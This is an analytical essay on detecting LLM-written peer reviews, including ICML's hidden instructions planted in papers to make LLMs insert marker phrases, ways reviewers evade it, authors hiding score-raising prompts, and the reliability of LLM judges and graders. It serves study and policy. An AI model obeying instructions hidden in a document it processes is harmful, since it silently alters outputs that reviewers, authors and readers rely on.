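Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss LLM-written reviews. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading LLMs followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time, so some reviews would have carried no mark. Reviewers could also find the instruction and work around it, or edit the phrases out of the review, and the method was publicly known for almost the entire review period. The organisers think the method may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the file to an LLM and pasted in its answer.

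### How much went undetected

In July 2026, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of ICML's reviewers. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. The survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught, so these 165 had escaped detection.

About 10,900 main-track reviewers worked under the ban. The table shows the estimated share of rule-breakers that ICML caught if the survey figure is correct, double the true figure, or half of it.

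| Uncaught reviewers who used an LLM | All LLM users under the ban, including the 506 caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,700 | 30% |
| 22.5% | 2,850 | 18% |
| 45% | 5,200 | 10% |

The true rate could well be higher than 22.5%. Only 1,311 of nearly 18,000 reviewers responded, and those who had broken the rule had reason to ignore the survey or deny having done so. Winners of ICML's top reviewing award were overrepresented among respondents, but correcting for this raised the figure only to 23.3%.

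Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on 500 reviews by people whom ICML had randomly assigned to the ban. Pangram classed 48.2% as human-written, so more than half appeared to contain some AI text. This is consistent with underreporting in the survey, but it isn't a reliable count of violations. It includes reviews that Pangram labeled "mixed", a less dependable category, and the spelling and grammar tools that the ban allowed may also leave traces.

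Many violations were probably minor. Among all reviewers who used an LLM, under either policy, 73.8% had it edit or polish their writing and 66.5% used it to understand the paper. If a reviewer asks a chatbot to explain a theorem and then writes the review alone, the planted phrases won't appear in the review. The check then misses a violation of the ban, but not an LLM-written review.

The permissive group gives a better estimate of how many LLM-drafted reviews the test missed. In that group, 16.2% of surveyed reviewers said an LLM had drafted an outline or part of a review, which the policy prohibited, but only 2.9% of reviews contained both phrases. The phrases therefore appeared in about 18% of LLM-drafted reviews if those reviewers used an LLM to draft all their reviews, or about 36% if they used one for half.

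If the detection rates were the same under the ban, the 795 flagged reviews would imply that ICML missed another 1,400 to 3,600 reviews partly drafted by an LLM. This rough estimate may be too low, because reviewers under the ban had more reason to hide their LLM use.

### Why similar scores don't settle the matter

Kim and colleagues found that the policy hardly affected scores. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed LLM help, ICML randomly moved 1,686 to the policy that banned it. These papers averaged 3.31 on the form's 1-to-6 scale, compared with 3.32 for those that stayed under the permissive policy. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others.

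ICML also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either one. For the 940 papers with at least one randomised reviewer under each policy, the average scores differed by only 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). Reviews were slightly longer under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues also found that area chairs rated these reviews slightly higher in comparisons between papers, but not in comparisons between randomised reviewers of the same paper.

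Pangram classed 35.4% of the reviews from people randomly assigned to the permissive policy as human-written, 12.8 percentage points less than under the ban. The assigned policy therefore changed reviewers' behaviour, so rule-breaking alone can't explain the similar scores. But both policies prohibited reviewers from letting an LLM judge the paper.

If other kinds of LLM help leave scores unchanged, the expected difference between the groups is

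Difference in average score = (p − c) × δ

where p and c are the shares of scores that an LLM chose under the permissive policy and the ban, and δ is the average amount by which those scores exceed what the reviewers would have given. Suppose LLMs chose 5% of scores under the permissive policy and 3% under the ban. (These shares are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) Even if LLMs scored papers three points too high, the groups would differ by only 0.06 points, which is within the confidence interval.

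Widespread rule-breaking makes the problem worse because LLM scores in both groups cancel out. If p equals c, the expected difference is zero no matter how much LLM scores differ from human ones. The two groups can also have the same average if LLMs overrate weak papers and underrate strong ones. Baumann and colleagues compared LLM and human scores directly, and two LLMs scored papers much higher than human reviewers did. Their comparison is small but more relevant to whether LLMs score like people.

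### What a planted phrase proves

Finding both phrases is very strong evidence that an LLM processed the marked paper and that some of its output reached the review. Like other evidence from wording, it doesn't show whether the reviewer or the LLM chose the score. Both phrases could appear whether the reviewer copied the LLM's 4 or settled on a 4 before asking the LLM to justify it.

Agarwal and colleagues claim only that each flagged reviewer used an LLM at some point while composing the review. *AI's latest casualty* (2026) discusses the ICML case as part of a broader argument that LLMs let reviewers outsource their judgment without being accountable for it. Many of the 51 reviewers with flags on more than half of their reviews may well have outsourced their judgment, but the phrases can't confirm it.

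The same ambiguity applies to the permissive group, where the test flagged almost 1,000 reviews and ICML took no action over them. Those reviewers were allowed to give the paper to an LLM and have it polish their text, so the phrases could have come from permitted use.

### Whether a score could carry a mark

The organisers could also hide an instruction to give particular scores. ICML's form has four ratings from 1 to 4, an overall score from 1 to 6 and a confidence score from 1 to 5, which makes 7,680 combinations. If the organisers drew one at random for each paper, an honest reviewer would have a 1 in 7,680 chance of matching it, regardless of scoring habits. Across 53,000 honest reviews, that would produce about seven false flags.

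More importantly, the mark would change the paper's score. A good paper could receive a 1 because that number was drawn at random. Rao and colleagues point out the risk that authors will hide instructions that raise their scores. Organisers would find it hard to justify punishing those authors if they were also interfering with scores.

A finer scale would reduce the harm. Suppose reviewers scored papers from 0 to 99, and the hidden instruction specified only the last digit. An LLM could still choose between the 40s and the 70s, and the mark would change the score by at most nine points. An honest reviewer would match the digit by chance on one paper 10% of the time, and on all of five papers 1 time in 100,000. With 10,900 honest reviewers, the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 10%. Reducing that to ICML's 0.0001 would take about eight papers per reviewer, but the average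 was about five.

Unlike a planted phrase, such a mark would be evidence about the score itself. But it would be easy to remove, since changing a 67 to a 68 hardly affects the verdict. Rao and colleagues tested only marks made of words, so it is unclear how reliably LLMs would follow an instruction about digits.

Marked numbers seem more practical in paid labelling, where the buyer can add dummy questions and discard the answers. If ten dummy questions each contained a hidden instruction to choose a particular option, picked at random from five, an honest worker would match all ten by chance about once in ten million. A worker who used a chatbot for only some questions would be harder to catch.

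Unlike statistical detection, marking doesn't produce a higher rate of false positives as LLMs become more like people. But someone has to plant the marks before the judging starts, so the method can't help with an existing score, such as the grade on an essay that a student has already got back.

### Arguments over the penalty

The strongest argument for rejecting the papers is that the reviewers had accepted the rule. They confirmed on the review form that they had followed their assigned policy and understood that breaking it could get their own submissions rejected. Many authors had asked for reviews without LLMs. ICML also expects authors to review in return for the reviews they receive, and it warned that those who failed in this duty could have all their papers rejected.

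Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that researchers had given the strategy "overwhelming support". Shah helped develop the method, so he has an interest in defending it, but the usual objection to punishing people on a detector's evidence doesn't hold here because the error rate is low.

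The hidden-phrase test doesn't settle whether the punishment was proportionate. Rejection also hurt co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. A reviewer named on two submissions could lose both, while the 108 reviewers not named on an active submission lost none. Reviewers with one flagged review faced the same rejection as those with several, and the hidden phrases couldn't show whether any of them had let an LLM judge the paper. The test caught mainly careless users, so people who took more trouble to hide their LLM use were less likely to be punished.

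Other critics object to the hidden instructions themselves. NeurIPS used similar ones in 2026, and Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for it, called them "a trap that presumes bad faith". He at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the instructions, then reversed his decision after finding instructions in a second paper. The NeurIPS organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who didn't ask may have penalised them.

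A person might easily write the NeurIPS phrases that The Transmitter quotes, such as "The claims of the paper". Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS did not draw the phrases separately for each paper, ICML's calculation would not apply, and a match would be much weaker evidence. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details.

Several respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey called ICML's method "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Many wanted conferences to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their reviews instead of policing LLM use. Others blamed heavy workloads, which rejecting papers does little to fix. ICML's deletions added some work because area chairs had to replace the reviewers they had lost.

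The penalty could also lead reviewers to avoid policies that prohibit AI, as a critic quoted in Nature's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* predicted. Half of ICML's reviewers were willing to accept either policy, and the conference relied on many of them to review under the ban. If these reviewers chose the permissive policy next time, ICML would struggle to find enough people to review for authors who want no LLM involved.

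## What detection can add to trust in automated grading

If some of the supposedly human scores used to test an LLM judge came from an LLM, the test can make LLM judges look better than they are. A developer who downloads thousands of such scores usually can't ask anyone how they were produced, whereas a conference can ask its reviewers. Detection may be more useful here than for punishing individuals, because correcting the test requires only an estimate of how many scores came from LLMs.

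### Benchmarks built on human scores

Developers usually check an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Suppose a judge agrees with careful human labellers on 70% of yes-or-no questions, but the workers who labelled the benchmark copied 30% of their answers from the same model. On those answers, the developer is comparing the judge with itself. The measured agreement is

m = (1 − c) · a + c · s

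where a is the judge's agreement with people's own answers, c is the copied share, and s is how often the model repeats its own answer. If it always does, m is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79.

Copying can also rank a worse judge above a better one. If a rival model agrees with people on 75% of questions and with the first model on 72%, it scores 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.72, or about 0.74, on the contaminated benchmark. It therefore ranks below the first model, even though it agrees with people more often.

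A detector can help to correct this without accusing anyone. If it flags a share f of all labels, the copied share is

c = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. A detector that catches 80% of copied labels and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 27.5% of this benchmark. The formula then gives c = 0.30, and the first equation gives back the true agreement of 70%. The correction is only as good as the two error rates, which may be quite different for real workers than for the artificial copiers in most experiments.

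Deleting the flagged labels is riskier. J-Detector, for example, uses similarity to another LLM's scores as evidence of an LLM judge, so the human labels it wrongly flags may often be those that agree with LLMs. If 70 of 100 human labels match the judge's and a detector wrongly removes ten of those 70, measured agreement drops from 70% to 67% (60 of 90), making the judge look worse than it is.

Even labels known to come from people can give very different estimates of how well an LLM judge agrees with humans. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowd workers had rated separately. One LLM judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. The crowd workers agreed well with one another, so they were not answering at random, and the experts'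 ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the LLM's scores did. A benchmark's documentation therefore needs to identify who supplied the labels as well as whether they used an LLM.

### Labels that people approve

Many developers now show labellers an LLM's suggestion and ask them to approve or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, published in July 2025, tested how this affects the labels. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 410 annotators on Prolific. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, choosing from 20 themes. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form.

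Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the majority's labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen a list of its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, although neither model had changed.

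The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. Unassisted annotators found only four quotes in which people based their vaccination decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. When annotators could see GPT-4's list, they found 19 such quotes, and the motive tied for second most common.

Some of this shift could be an improvement, because a suggestion can remind an annotator of a theme they overlooked. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed more with each other (F1 of 0.62) than either did with unassisted people, so the models may label themes in a similar way that differs from how people do. Labels copied from one LLM can therefore raise the measured performance of another. The task was deliberately subjective and the annotators weren't specialists, so experts, or people labelling plain facts, might follow suggestions less.

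Detection is difficult for approved labels because the person would have chosen many of them anyway. If the suggestions never discouraged anyone from choosing a label, nearly half of the GPT-4 labels that the assisted majority chose (40 out of roughly 84) would have won a majority without any help. A detector could recognise all the GPT-4 labels the majority chose as typical of GPT-4 and still not identify which ones were chosen because of the suggestions.

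The usual signs of a careless worker were missing too. Annotators with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per quote, against 54 for those without, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They did not fail the comprehension checks significantly more often. Comparing workers with one another, as Zhang and colleagues do, is also better suited to detecting people who copy every answer. A developer who provides the suggestions openly can more simply collect a random share of the labels without suggestions and test models only on those.

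### Why the origin of a score matters

Accountability, consent and confidentiality are all arguments for caring whether a score came from an LLM, even when the score is accurate. Reviewers can explain a score they chose, and change it if the explanation fails, but if they copied the score they can only look for reasons afterwards. Many ICML authors had asked for reviews without LLMs, so even a good LLM review isn't what they agreed to. And a reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a public chatbot has shared it, regardless of the chatbot's response.

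These arguments are about what people owe one another. I think the strongest argument is that LLM reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, which would matter even to someone who cares only about accurate decisions.

Averaging several scores helps because one reviewer's error partly cancels another's. If the errors of n equally accurate reviewers have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

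independent reviews. With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviews are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of reviews is worth more than 3.3.

Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested up to eight LLMs from different model families on 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. Individual LLMs' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as human reviewers' scores agreed with each other. Together, however, eight LLMs scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the LLMs' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. Even the LLMs' pooled comments missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised. Using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity did not solve the problem.

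An editor who checked each of these reviewers separately would have found nothing wrong. The editor can't tell how much independent evidence three scores provide without also knowing how many came from LLMs.

Written criticisms show the same pattern. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no human counterpart, so one AI review can add something to a human panel, but a second adds less. Gusev found a smaller difference in real ICLR reviews from 2026 and 2027, where pairs flagged by a text detector shared 4.5 percentage points more of their criticisms than unflagged pairs. Part of that gap may exist because the detector tends to flag people who raise common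 criticisms.

Whether a score came from an LLM or a person also affects how easily authors can manipulate it. Before submitting a paper, an author can run it through a public chatbot as often as they like and keep whichever changes raise the score, which they can't do with the human reviewers. AI reviewers can also be sensitive to superficial rewording, a problem that both Baumann and colleagues and *Style over Substance?* (2026) examine.

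### Why quality might matter more

An author who receives a correct and useful criticism can act on it without knowing who wrote it. Having a human reviewer also does little to guarantee a good review. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) describes an experiment at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) in which two groups reviewed the same papers. The results implied that only 43% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the conference repeated the process. If an LLM gives better reviews than the people available, a rule against using it protects the reviewers' role but leaves authors with worse reviews.

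The most direct evidence for this position comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). It uses 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a service at Harvard that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Because these reviewers were paid, they had more time and more reason to be careful than most volunteers. Of the manuscript authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

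In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, another company's model, then compared each AI review with the human one. It ranked the two overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and communication, and scored each from 0 to 10. A review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

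EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review won 132 of 134 comparisons, and that the verdict in the other two changed with the order of the reviews. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing where the reviews came from. They preferred the AI review in 26 of the 30 judgments. A check of individual claims found errors in 5.5% of the assessments for the AI reviews made without tools and 15.9% of those for the human reviews.

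An LLM judge might prefer text written by an LLM. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage. They also kept it among reviews of similar length. The editors' verdicts also favored the AI reviews, but the editors hadn't read the manuscripts, so they were better able to judge whether a criticism sounded convincing than whether it was right. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) relays further objections that almost all the papers were quantitative, that an LLM had produced the areas of comparison, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects.

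Even this experiment depends on knowing where the reviews came from. If some of the paid experts had used an LLM, the experiment would partly have compared one LLM with another. King and Worthington argue that the experts wrote their own reviews, because many of the reviews predate ChatGPT and their quality and style didn't change over time. This is a reasonable informal check, but it could miss a few experts who used an LLM carefully.

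More importantly, the experiment compared comments, not scores. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal, and King and Worthington did not test whether AI reviews lead to better publication decisions. Turner concludes that AI can do much of the work of improving papers, but that an accountable person should still decide what a journal publishes.

Evidence on verdicts is less favourable. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four LLMs 200 articles that leading journals had published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Published articles can have real faults, so the harsh verdicts weren't all wrong, but models that differ this much can't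 all be reliable.

The case for quality is therefore stronger for comments than for bare scores, because an author can check a criticism against the paper. The author can't check a bare 6 this way, so trust in it has to come from knowing how it was produced.

### Scoring the same work again

One simple check is to have the same model grade the same work several times. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Zongrui Yang and his team had models score each of 200 ICLR papers ten times. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for roughly a third.

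Requiring ten identical scores is a demanding test, and the share of items that pass depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model gives its usual score with probability q, all n runs will match with probability of about qⁿ. The last column of the table below uses this formula to estimate how often a single run differs from the usual score, assuming that all items are equally unstable. *Into the Unknown* (2026) graded research by AI agents, and *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded students' programming notebooks.

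| Study | Model | Runs | Same result every time | Estimated departures per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland, ICLR papers | GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 56.5% | 6% |
| *Into the Unknown* | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 86.5% | 4% |
| *Into the Unknown* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 57.7% | 13% |
| *Beyond Unit Tests* | GPT-4.1 | 5 | 65.2% | 8% |
| *Beyond Unit Tests* | GPT-5 | 5 | 13.0% | 33% |

The Auckland result looks less alarming this way. Voss also reports that, for every model, all ten scores were within one point of each other on at least 91.5% of papers, though one point can still change the outcome for a borderline paper.

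The notebook grades were less stable partly because each was a total of many smaller marks, any of which could change. In a class of only 23 students, GPT-4.1 gave 15 the same total in all five runs, and its totals for any student differed by at most one point. GPT-5 gave only three students the same total every time, and one student's totals differed by five points. The researchers connect this difference to temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, which they could set to zero for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5.

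Newer models graded whole projects more consistently. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) had seven models grade student-style work three times. The average difference between a model's grades for the same project ranged from 2 percentage points for GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 to 5 for GLM-5.3 Flash. When the writers revised their work in the third round, 76% of the changes in Gemini 3.8 Flash's grades were smaller than the typical difference between its grades for the same project. A student's mark could therefore easily rise by chance after such a revision.

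For a student who has received only one grade, this kind of check is more useful than detection. A score-based detector can infer almost nothing from a single mark, but a school that openly uses an LLM can grade every assignment several times before it releases the results. A teacher could then mark the assignments whose scores vary between runs. At the GPT-4.1 price given in *Beyond Unit Tests*, five runs would cost about 55 cents per student.

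Stable scores can still be wrong. A model that gives every essay 14 out of 20 is consistent. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra's four runs agreed completely on one of the stricter decisions because the model never passed any submission. Repeated scoring can show that a grade is unreliable, but finding out whether a stable grade is fair still requires comparing the grades with careful human marking.

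### Labelled reviews and retained records

Labelling AI reviews removes the need to guess where a review came from. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers in full review. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the system produced all of them in less than 24 hours. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but found them too long and poor at separating serious problems from minor ones.

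Labelling lets readers decide how much weight to give a review. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) reports that about one in seven of the committee members and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation, while more than half said it hadn't. The AI review supplemented the assessments of at least two human reviewers for each paper.

However, as Verma points out, the pilot can't show whether the human reviewers secretly used AI too. A labelled AI review could even make secret use easier, because a reviewer who sees it can borrow its points without opening a chatbot. Detectors that compare claims could use the labelled review as a reference, but they couldn't tell borrowing from honest agreement.

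A label saying only "AI" also leaves out the model and version, which strongly affect the score. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. The strictest gave an average of 3.95 and the most generous 8.43, and they often disagreed about which papers were better. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found large differences between versions of the same model. The share of ICLR 2027 submissions rated as acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus. Telling the models that the conference accepts 30% of papers did not remove the gap.

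A useful grading record would therefore include the exact model version, the prompt and rubric, the temperature, and the result of every run. Without the version, an auditor who repeats the scoring could mistake a model update for a grading error. Guo found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 ranked 57 papers fairly similarly (correlation 0.73), but the shares of papers they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. An auditor can partly allow for such a shift by comparing ranks, but only if the record shows that the model changed.

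A model's original output is better evidence than a later reconstruction, because a model that reassesses an old paper may recall its outcome. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers that it flagged as recognised, whereas Guo would have expected it to accept about five.

When a person and an LLM both contribute to a mark, the record should also show what the person thought first, because no detector can recover that from the final mark alone. A teacher could enter a provisional mark before seeing the model's suggestion, and the school could store both along with the final mark. If the teacher changed the mark to match the suggestion nearly every time, the school would know that its human check was adding little.

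Records and labels still depend on people being honest about when they used an LLM. A detector can check this across a whole group, using the same formula that estimates copied labels in a benchmark. Suppose reviewers declare that an LLM chose 5% of their scores, but a well-calibrated detector estimates the share at 25%. The organisers would know that reviewers were under-reporting their LLM use, and could change the rules or the workload without deciding which reviewers had lied.
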